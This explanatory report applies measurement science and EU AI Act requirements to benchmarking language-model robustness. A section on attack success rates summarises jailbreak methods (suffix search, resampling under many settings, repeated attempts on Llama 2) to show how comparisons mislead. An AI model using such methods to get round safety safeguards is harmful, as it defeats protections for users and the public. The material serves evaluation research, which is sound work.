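# Reference methods, measurement uncertainty and laboratory comparisons for testing the robustness of language models

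## What measurement science asks of a test result

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies, research groups and public authorities test these models for ability, robustness and responsibility. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs or working conditions change in stated ways, including through deliberate attack. Responsibility covers properties such as refusing harmful requests, treating groups of people fairly and not inventing facts. Two laboratories that test the same model for one of these properties can get different results. If neither states how far its result could be off, a reader cannot tell whether the difference matters. Metrology, the science of measurement, has an established way of handling this problem for lengths, masses and chemical concentrations, and much of it also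 applies to language models.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, called items, with rules for giving them to a model and scoring its replies. An item might be a school mathematics problem with a known answer, or a request for help with a crime, which the model should refuse. The tester puts each item in a prompt, the full text given to the model, which also includes instructions about the form of the answer and sometimes a few worked examples. In a robustness test, the tester also alters the items, for instance with spelling mistakes, rephrasings or text designed to break the model's safeguards, and compares the results with those for the unaltered items.

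The model builds its reply from small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could add, and the software around it picks one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures give less probable tokens a larger chance, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. Even at zero, small numerical differences in the computing hardware can change a reply. Because replies can vary between runs, testers often run several trials of each item.

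A grader then decides whether each reply passes. It may be a short program that compares the final number with a stored answer, a second language model with written marking instructions, or a person. The score is usually the share of replies that pass. With n items and k trials of each, and with g = 1 for a pass and g = 0 for a failure,

score = (sum of all g) / (n × k).

A test of 500 items with four trials each gives 2,000 replies, and 1,720 passes make a score of 86%. The tester could reasonably have chosen a different prompt wording, temperature or grader, and any of these might have changed the score.

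### The vocabulary and the guide

Metrologists rely on two basic documents. One is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM, 2012), which defines the field's terms. Eight organizations, including the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), write it together as the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The VIM assumes that the basic principles of measurement are the same in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering.

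The companion document, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), explains how a laboratory should work out and report the uncertainty of a result. Its core text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), sets general rules for a broad range of measurements. The GUM has since grown into a suite of documents, and JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) introduces it. JCGM warns that the evaluation of uncertainty is "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one", because it depends on detailed knowledge of what is being measured and how.

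ISO, the international standards body, counted 454 standards that refer to the VIM and 747 that refer to the GUM, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues explain in *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024) that accredited laboratories that calibrate instruments must comply with the GUM, while accredited testing laboratories must evaluate or at least estimate their uncertainty but may use other guidance. A laboratory that benchmarks language models would presumably count as a testing laboratory, and so would have some freedom in its choice of method.

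### Weighing a bag of flour

Suppose a shopkeeper weighs a bag of flour five times on the shop scale and gets 1,013, 1,015, 1,014, 1,016 and 1,012 g. The mean is 1,014 g.

To interpret that number, the shopkeeper first has to decide whether the scale should measure the flour alone or the flour and paper together. Flour takes up moisture from the air, so the shopkeeper also has to choose between its mass today and its mass on the day of packing. The quantity chosen is the measurand, which OIML defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". In an example from the same document, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C, so the reading needs a correction. No definition covers every detail. The vagueness that remains is called definitional uncertainty, and no scale, however good, can reduce the total measurement uncertainty below it.

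Error is the measured value minus a reference value. If the flour really weighs 1,002 g, the mean reading has an error of 12 g. But the shopkeeper is weighing the flour because its true weight is unknown, so the error is unknown too. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) describes uncertainty as how large the error might be, since the error itself usually cannot be known. A complete result therefore includes both the measured value and its uncertainty, as in Piano's example of a length of 50.00 ± 0.02 mm. The figure after the sign is the expanded uncertainty, which is a standard uncertainty (a standard deviation) multiplied by a coverage factor, usually 2 for about 95% coverage.

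Metrologists still disagree about how to define measurement uncertainty. The VIM defines it as a "non-negative parameter" that characterises the spread of the values attributed to the measurand. A rival wording defines it as the doubt that remains about the value after measuring. JCGM records that about 450 people gave an opinion on the rival wording at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds favoured it, and half wanted more justification. The working group kept the old definition in its draft of the next edition, and in January 2026 the committee agreed to put that draft to a six-month vote. The choice seems to make little difference to a laboratory's calculations.

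The five readings scatter randomly by a gram or two around their mean (their standard deviation is about 1.6 g), and averaging more readings reduces the influence of this scatter. The 12 g excess is systematic. It affects every reading, perhaps because of dried dough on the pan, so the average of ten thousand more weighings would still be about 12 g too high, at 1,014 g. Systematic errors are often hard to detect without calibration or comparison with a reference, as Piano points out. Similarly, a laboratory that reruns its own benchmark many times may get a narrow band of scores and learn nothing about a mistake that all the runs share.

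The spread of the readings depends on what the shopkeeper keeps the same. OIML uses the term repeatability when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place all stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Reproducibility applies when the places, operators and measuring systems differ, and the procedures may differ too. Intermediate precision falls between the two, with one place following the same procedure over a long period while staff or equipment change. If the shop next door weighs the same bag and gets 1,003 g, the 11 g gap reveals a disagreement that the first shop's five readings could not have shown.

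To find the cause, the shopkeeper borrows a weight with a certified mass of 1,000 g, and the scale shows 1,012 g. Calibration means establishing this relation between known values and readings, then using it to turn later readings into results. A reading of 1,014 g, for example, becomes a result of 1,002 g. Turning a screw until the display shows 1,000 g is adjustment, not calibration. Suppose the scatter, the correction and the doubt about the certified weight combine under the GUM's rules to give a standard uncertainty of 1.5 g. With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 1,002 ± 3 g.

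The borrowed weight deserves trust because a calibration laboratory compared it with a better weight, which had itself been compared with a better one, and so on up to a national institute's realisation of the kilogram. A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons ties it to a reference. Each comparison adds some uncertainty. OIML notes that a traceable result can still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain a plain mistake.

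These terms have fairly direct counterparts in the testing of language models.

| Term | Counterpart in a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Measurand | The pass rate of one exact model version on a described population of questions, with a stated prompt, temperature and grading rule |
| Random effect | The luck of token sampling, which gives 86% in one run and 85.3% in the next |
| Systematic effect | A grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, run after run |
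| Repeatability | The spread of scores when one laboratory soon reruns an unchanged test |
| Reproducibility | The spread of scores when several laboratories test the same model with their own staff and software |
| Calibration | Comparing a grader's verdicts with established labels, and correcting the score accordingly |
| Traceability | A documented chain from the score back to an agreed reference |

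### Answer uncertainty and score uncertainty

Language model researchers mostly use "uncertainty" in a different sense, to mean the uncertainty of a single answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might assign a probability of 70% to "Canberra", and a user would want to know whether to trust that figure. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, survey methods for estimating such figures and report that recent models are overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. They also note that definitions vary, and that some authors treat uncertainty and confidence as the same thing.

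"Calibration", like "uncertainty", has a different meaning in this literature than in measurement science. Calibrating a scale involves comparing it with a certified weight, whereas a language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Score uncertainty is the doubt about the result of a whole benchmark, such as the 86% in the earlier example. It can be small even when answer uncertainty is large. If a model does no better than guess on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each answer is a coin toss, but the score will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation from the guessing of only half a percentage point. Score uncertainty can also be large when answer uncertainty is small. A model may answer 20 questions with 99% confidence each and get 18 right. Its score of 90% is a poor guide to its ability,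 because it could easily get 16 or 20 right on another 20 questions of the same kind.

The two quantities are related. Abbasli and colleagues observe that vague prompts, random token choice and ambiguous meanings all contribute to answer uncertainty, and the same causes can shift a score. A tester can also benchmark answer uncertainty by measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The result is also a score and needs its own uncertainty estimate.

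Metrologists who write about AI have not always kept to the metrological sense either. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, Paul Duncan names uncertainty as a field in which metrology institutes could lead, but he means the uncertainty of an AI system's outputs. JCGM reports that a workshop on AI held by the GUM working group in November 2025 concluded that the two communities need a shared terminology. From here on, "uncertainty" without a qualifier means the uncertainty of a score, and "calibration" has the metrologist's sense.

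### Where the comparison with weighing is weak

Robustness has no unit. A gram is the same everywhere, but a robustness score of 86% means 86% of the items in a particular test. Metrology already deals with similar quantities, such as the Rockwell hardness of metals, which has no unit in the ordinary sense. Its value is a number plus a reference to the procedure that produced it. OIML classes it as an ordinal quantity, which means that hardness values can be ranked but their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Robustness looks similar. A model that withstands 80% of the attacks in a test is not necessarily twice as robust as one that withstands 40%. A harder set of attacks might put the two at 30% and 25%, or reverse their order.

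The lack of a unit is also a problem for traceability. JCGM allows a measurement to be a computational process and to concern a "virtual object", so language models are not excluded in principle. But according to the same passage, the process should include a comparison with a measurement standard and give an estimate traceable to a unit, and robustness has no such standard. The VIM, however, also allows a chain of calibrations to end in a measurement procedure. An agreed written method with a controlled set of reference items might therefore serve as the reference for robustness tests. This idea is an extrapolation from hardness testing, and it would depend on laboratories agreeing on the method.

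Grading raises a further difficulty. Whether a reply is harmful or harmless is what metrologists call a nominal property, one without magnitude, like the colour of a spot test in chemistry. OIML states that measurement "does not apply to nominal properties", though it does include counting. On this reading, the grader classifies the replies and only counting them afterwards is measurement, but doubt about the classification still carries over into the count. The draft fourth edition of the VIM treats nominal properties more fully, and JCGM says the draft draws on a vocabulary from clinical laboratories that includes a separate concept of "examination uncertainty". Graders of language-model replies may find the draft's treatment of nominal properties more useful than the parts about instruments.

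The GUM also treats definitional uncertainty as negligible next to the other components. That assumption is harmless for a bag of flour, but it may well be false for "robustness to rephrasing". Two competent laboratories could write different rephrasings that all fit the definition and obtain scores several points apart, without either having made a mistake. A tighter definition of the measurand would close that gap, but more trials would not.

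The object being tested can also change. A brass weight changes slowly, and metrologists have ways to allow for its drift. But the maker of an online language model can replace it overnight, or change its hidden instructions or safety filters, without changing its name. If two laboratories test "the same" model a week apart and disagree, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the cause lies in one of the laboratories or in the model. Testing can also alter what later tests measure. The VIM gives the physical example of a voltmeter that draws current from a battery and so lowers the voltage it is meant to measure. A technician can calculate the correction from the resistances involved, but no comparable formula exists for benchmark items that leak into the next model's training data.

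Laboratories can partly work around this by repeatedly testing a check model, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are frozen and published. A change in its score suggests that the laboratory's procedure has changed. It doesn't show whether a commercial model has changed over the same period.

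## Finding out what the law requires to be measured

Before a laboratory can define a measurand for a legal requirement, it has to establish what the law requires and of whom. The main law in Europe is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no pass mark for any of them. The standards bodies that should supply the technical detail did not open separate projects for accuracy and robustness until August 2026.

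### An "appropriate" level

Under Article 15(1), high-risk AI systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines what accuracy means in the Act. In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. In its request for standards, the European Commission explained accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The provider therefore has to choose a quantity that represents the task.

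The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems sort 1,000 job applications, of which 100 come from suitable candidates. System A rejects 5 suitable candidates and lets through 60 unsuitable ones, so it is right 935 times, an accuracy of 93.5%. System B rejects 40 suitable candidates and lets through 10 unsuitable ones, for an accuracy of 95%. B is more accurate overall, but it rejects 40% of the suitable candidates, compared with 5% for A. In a medical example from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, an app that never reports melanoma could come close to 99.8% accuracy across the whole population because the disease is so rare.

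They identify four choices that decide whether a system counts as accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how and on what data to measure them, and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors are tolerable. At the time of their analysis, no adopted standard, guideline or court decision had settled what "appropriate" means. Even if a laboratory measures the error rates of systems A and B very precisely, somebody still has to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

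The open wording is deliberate. EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think this works less well for AI than for lifts or machinery, because AI models are statistically complex and the right level of performance depends heavily on what they are used for.

The same adjective applies to robustness, so a provider again has to say which aspect of performance should hold up, and against which changes in the input or surroundings. Researchers often use robustness in a wide sense that includes resistance to deliberate attack. Article 15(1), however, lists cybersecurity separately, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks by third parties as different risks. A test with prompts written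 to break a model's safeguards may therefore count as evidence on cybersecurity. Laboratories would do well to report results for accidental changes and for attacks separately, so that a provider can use each as evidence for the relevant requirement.

### Measurement methods and declared metrics

Article 15(2) tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Recital 74, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, names possible partners, including "metrology and benchmarking authorities" (text from Holistic AI's *Recital 74*). Under the recital, the Commission should also work with international partners on metrology for AI. The recital cites the EU directives on weighing and measuring instruments.

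The shop scale from the flour example falls under one of those directives. EU law sets numerical maximum permissible errors for such scales, but Article 15 sets no such limit. The word "encourage" also does not oblige the Commission to produce a method itself. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15(2) foresees.

According to Recital 74, providers should still declare the expected level of performance metrics in the instructions for use, in terms that the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) can easily understand. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe it, Annex IV of the Act, on technical documentation, also requires providers to list their accuracy metrics, justify them for the system in question, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant persons or groups.

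Neither the recital nor this account of Annex IV mentions the uncertainty of the declared figure. If a provider declares 86% and a public authority tests the system and gets 83%, the difference alone does not show that the declaration was wrong. Figures for groups are even less certain, because a test of 2,000 items may contain only 50 that concern a small group. At a pass rate of 86%, the random selection of those 50 items alone gives a standard uncertainty of about 5 percentage points.

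### When a product with a language model inside is high-risk

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems. A language model on its own is not one, but a system built on it can be, depending on its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including education, hiring, law enforcement and access to public services, and a system intended for one of these is normally high-risk. A system that poses no significant risk is an exception, but the provider must document why it qualifies before the system goes on the market.

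A system can also become high-risk through product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. It excludes AI that serves only for user assistance, convenience or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A chatbot that explains a device's settings would therefore usually not count as a safety component.

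Article 15 applies to a program that ranks job applicants but not to a recipe app, even if both use the same language model. An employer who gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties.

The object under test is then the whole system, including the hidden instructions, the filters and any documents the system looks up before it answers. A robustness score for the bare model is only part of the evidence, because a filter may stop an attack that works on the bare model, and a badly written instruction may create a weakness that the bare model does not have.

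Testing the whole system may require help from the company that made the model. Under the amended Article 25, a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. If someone else turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody should make such a change. If it has said so, the employer with the chatbot could have a provider's duties but little more than the ordinary user interface to test with.

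### Separate duties for the most capable models

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, of which large language models are the typical example, regardless of the products they are used in. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

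Article 55 and Article 15 therefore call for different tests. Tests under Article 55 assess whether a model could contribute to large-scale harm, while tests under Article 15 assess how well a product does its intended job. When a company builds another company's model with systemic risk into a high-risk system, both sets of duties apply along the supply chain, and the two companies will probably want to reuse each other's results. They can do so only if each result comes with the exact model version and the test conditions.

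The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document of July 2025, describes how model providers can meet their duties. Under its Appendix 3, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that a result reflects the model's behaviour in the test rather than a flaw in the test. Systematic effects, such as those from a faulty grader, undermine internal validity. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test, which depends on how well the test items represent real use.

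Machine-learning researchers often call a result reproducible if someone else can obtain it by rerunning the same code on the same data, but the metrological sense of the word requires more. A provider could publish its code and have an outsider obtain the same score without knowing whether a laboratory that wrote its own software from the same description would agree.

Adhering to the Code carries less legal weight than complying with a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council note in the 2026 amendment that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

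### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them, giving the late arrival of standards and guidance as one reason. National authorities were late too. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under the laws in Annex I. These dates are fixed, so another delay in the standards would not change them. The Commission is also to publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15.

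Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the language model inside a product seems to be a significant change. A small update is harder to judge, and repeated tests of the system before and after it could help to decide whether the change is significant.

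One rule relevant to measurement applies earlier, from 2 December 2026, and is not limited to high-risk systems. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and also systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose safeguards do not reliably prevent it. According to the amendment's recitals, adequate safeguards must prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users make foreseeable attempts to get round them. Many products that run on language models can now produce images. For these products, the rule implies a robustness measurement of how often prohibited output appears after a stated amount of misuse. The law does not specify how low that rate must be.

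### What a standard would change, and how far the drafts have come

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested. If a high-risk system conforms to one, and the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request for AI standards links this presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission put it more strongly, writing that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that the standards are voluntary and that providers remain fully responsible for meeting the Act.

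A robustness test in a journal article is one option among many, and a provider who uses it must argue that it is suitable. If a cited standard included the same test, the presumption would give the provider a strong legal reason to prefer it.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness separately. CEN and CENELEC at first combined the two in draft prEN 18229-2, the second part of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework". In May 2026 the draft was at the end of the committee stage, before public enquiry, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

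The numbering then changed. In July 2026 a data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. The German institute's page for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency. On 4 August 2026 DIN began projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. The committee most likely split the combined draft and gave its old number to transparency. The numbers to look for are therefore prEN 18229-4 for accuracy and prEN 18229-5 for robustness.

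Older documents now direct readers to the wrong draft. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, offers a non-binding robustness guide for use until the standards are available, and the guide refers readers to prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the same number.

The timetable looks tight. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional, temporary measures that the two bodies took to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. Projects that opened in August 2026 seem unlikely to meet that target, although the committee may be able to reuse text from the combined draft. The first of the new legal dates falls just under 16 months after the projects opened, and by then the standards need to have gone through a public enquiry, a vote, a review by the Commission and citation in the Official Journal.

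The standard on quality management, EN 18286, is much further along. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a practical framework for AI governance. Such a standard concerns how a company organises and documents its work, so a company could follow it and still have no sound figure for the robustness of its product.

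Even the finished accuracy standard may not contain a test that a laboratory could run. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics but to leave the hard choices to providers. A method for language models would fit better in narrower standards. Portail Qualité lists two international projects, still in development, that are closer to what a laboratory would need: ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating natural language processing systems and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI.

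### COMPL-AI, an early translation into benchmarks

In October 2024, before the standards were ready, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) published *COMPL-AI Framework*, which they describe as the first technical interpretation of the Act for language models. They collected the duties for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and models with systemic risk, and grouped them under the six ethical principles that the Act discusses, including that of technical robustness and safety. They then rewrote the duties as technical requirements, labelled each with the legal category it came from, and looked for existing benchmarks that could test it. They ran the resulting suite on 12 well-known models.

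Smaller models generally scored poorly on technical robustness and safety, and almost all the models had trouble with diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The benchmarks for ability were thorough, but others, including those for privacy, were often so simple and brittle that their results were inconclusive. For some requirements, Guldimann and colleagues had no adequate tool. The Act requires "appropriate" explainability, for example, but they could not establish how to measure it or how much would be enough.

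COMPL-AI shows that a team can turn legal text into runnable tests, but not that another team would arrive at the same ones. The team had to choose how to turn each duty into technical requirements and which benchmarks to use for them. Because it relied on existing benchmarks, the suite partly reflects what researchers had happened to build. The definitional uncertainty may therefore be large. Running the tests from two independent translations of Article 15 on the same models would give a first idea of its size.

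The suite also tests models outside any particular product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate models to compare them, whereas the Act calls for evaluation in the setting where people will use the system. A low COMPL-AI score on a requirement for high-risk systems is a reason to examine a product built on that model more closely, but it cannot establish a breach of Article 15. Guldimann and colleagues warn that their results have no legal force.

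### Audit laws in American states

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act focus on how the developers of the most powerful models manage severe risks. An audit under such a law compares a developer's conduct with its safety procedures. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests it had promised and kept proper records, even if nobody knows how large the error in the scores could be. Article 15, by contrast, concerns the product's performance, so the size of that error bears directly on compliance. American auditors would still benefit from agreed test methods, because without them they have little basis for judging whether a score is right.

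### From legal phrase to quantity

The quantities in the middle column are one possible reading. None of the legal texts defines them in this form.

| Legal phrase or duty | Quantity implied | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" accuracy (Article 15(1)) | Rates of each type of error on the system's intended task | The metrics, the population of test items and the threshold |
| "Appropriate" robustness (Article 15(1)) | Loss of performance when inputs or conditions change in stated ways | Which changes, how severe, and how much loss is acceptable |
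| "Appropriate" cybersecurity (Article 15(1)) | Share of attacks that succeed | The attacker's skill, methods and number of attempts |
| Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle (Article 15(1)) | Change in the same metrics between dates or versions | How often to retest, and how much drift is acceptable |
| Declared level of performance metrics (Recital 74) | A score under stated test conditions | The uncertainty of the score, and how closely a later test must agree |
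| Accuracy for relevant persons or groups (Annex IV) | A separate score for each group | Which groups, and how many items for each |
| Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Rate of dangerous behaviour under attack | The set of attacks, the effort behind them and the grading rule |
| Reproducibility of evaluations (Code of Practice, Appendix 3) | Spread of results when others repeat the evaluation | Whether others reuse the same software or write their own, and what spread is acceptable |
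| "Reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" (Article 5, from December 2026) | Rate of prohibited output under foreseeable misuse | The rate that counts, and the amount of misuse to simulate |

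## Defining robustness and responsibility as measurable quantities

The AI Act doesn't specify which quantity an "appropriate" level of robustness refers to, and technical definitions don't settle this either. NIST, the American standards institute, defines robustness in a draft guide to benchmarking as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). This definition leaves open which circumstances count and how to combine their results into one number. Either choice can change which of two models looks more robust.

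### Four kinds of robustness figure

Suppose a laboratory has five requests that a model should refuse, such as one for help with a burglary. It gives each request to models A and B in the original wording and in four rewordings, and records 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer.

| Request | A, original | A, four rewordings | B, original | B, four rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
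| 2 | 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

Let n be the number of requests (5), k the number of rewordings of each (4), g the result for one rewording, and R₀ the share of refusals in the original wording. The same results then give these figures:

| Quantity | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | (sum of all g) / (n × k) | 80% | 65% |
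| Success on the worst of k rewordings | (requests with g = 1 for all k rewordings) / n | 20% | 60% |
| Loss relative to unchanged inputs | 1 − (average success / R₀) | 20% | −8% |
| Attack success rate, one random rewording | 1 − average success | 20% | 35% |
| Attack success rate, all four rewordings | (requests with at least one g = 0) / n | 80% | 40% |

Model A is better on average and against an attacker with one attempt, while Model B is better on the worst rewording, on relative loss and against an attacker who tries all four rewordings. A's four failures are each on a different request, whereas B's seven are all on two requests. The worst case matters more for a persistent attacker, but the average is probably more useful for ordinary users, who phrase their requests in many different ways. The average treats the four rewordings as equally likely, though a laboratory that knows how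 users write could weight them differently.

B's negative loss means it did slightly better on the rewordings than on the originals. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness as the ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to accuracy under unchanged conditions, capped at 1. By this metric, A scores 0.80 and B scores 1.00, although B gave harmful answers to two of the five original requests. A model that is equally bad under all conditions would also score 1.00. The ratio is useful for separating robustness from general ability, but readers need to see the baseline accuracy next to it.

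Worst-case robustness depends on k, the number of rewordings tested. If a model has an independent 95% chance of refusing each rewording, it will refuse all of 4 rewordings 81% of the time, but all of 20 only 36% of the time. Laboratories that report worst-case robustness with different values of k are therefore measuring different quantities. The failures may also have nothing to do with the wording, since random token sampling could produce the same pattern.

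### When attack success rates are comparable

For deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks, testers usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work. A goal is a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website, and the attacker may have one attempt at it or several hundred. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

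1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 1%, the chance is 1% for a single attempt and 98% for 392 attempts.

In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation, which samples replies under many different software settings, had a success rate of 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, had a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method had 392 chances per request (8 replies under each of 49 settings), while the second had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

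They then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful prompts and 49 replies under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. In another test, they sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a different grader.

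Chouldechova and colleagues say that a meaningful comparison requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing, which rules out comparing one attempt with 392. Measurement validity means that the observed rates are sound estimates of those quantities. The 160 requests also posed a problem for measurement validity. They included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without harm. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's usage policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

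Grading errors can also create a difference between systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate is

(share of real successes that the grader recognises) × α + (share of failures that it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

In an example from the same paper, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the grader recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes for one system, and 90% and 30% for the other. The error is systematic, so testing more prompts would not remove it.

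To define an attack success rate, a laboratory has to state what counts as success, which population of goals the rate covers, what the attacker knows and can do, and how many attempts the attacker gets for each goal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the diagnosis by Chouldechova and colleagues as qualitative, because it doesn't quantify how strong a conclusion a given result can support.

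### Reliability metrics for agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. A single final score gives little information about how it behaves during those steps. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, measured by twelve metrics in total. The three robustness metrics cover faulty tools, changes in the agent's working environment and reworded instructions, but not deliberate attacks.

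One of their consistency metrics shows why accuracy is not enough. They run each task several times, compute its pass rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose two agents each pass half of all runs. One always passes the same half of the tasks and scores 1. The other has an even chance of passing each task, so its true consistency is 0. In Princeton University's comment to NIST, the researchers note that a developer can work on a fixed set of failures, but failures that change from run to run are much harder to guard against. The measured score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.2 on average, because five runs cannot split evenly between passes and failures.

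The comment to NIST reports results for 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over more than 500 benchmark runs. The later conference paper covers 15 models. The tasks came from GAIA (165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files) and τ-bench (simulated customer service). Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, used a language model to write five rewordings of it, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed names and data formats. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

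Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled faulty tools and changed formats well, though these changes were only a small sample of what an agent may encounter in use. Models differed more in how well they handled rewording, a contrast that a single figure for "robustness" would hide. The study was limited to two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each.

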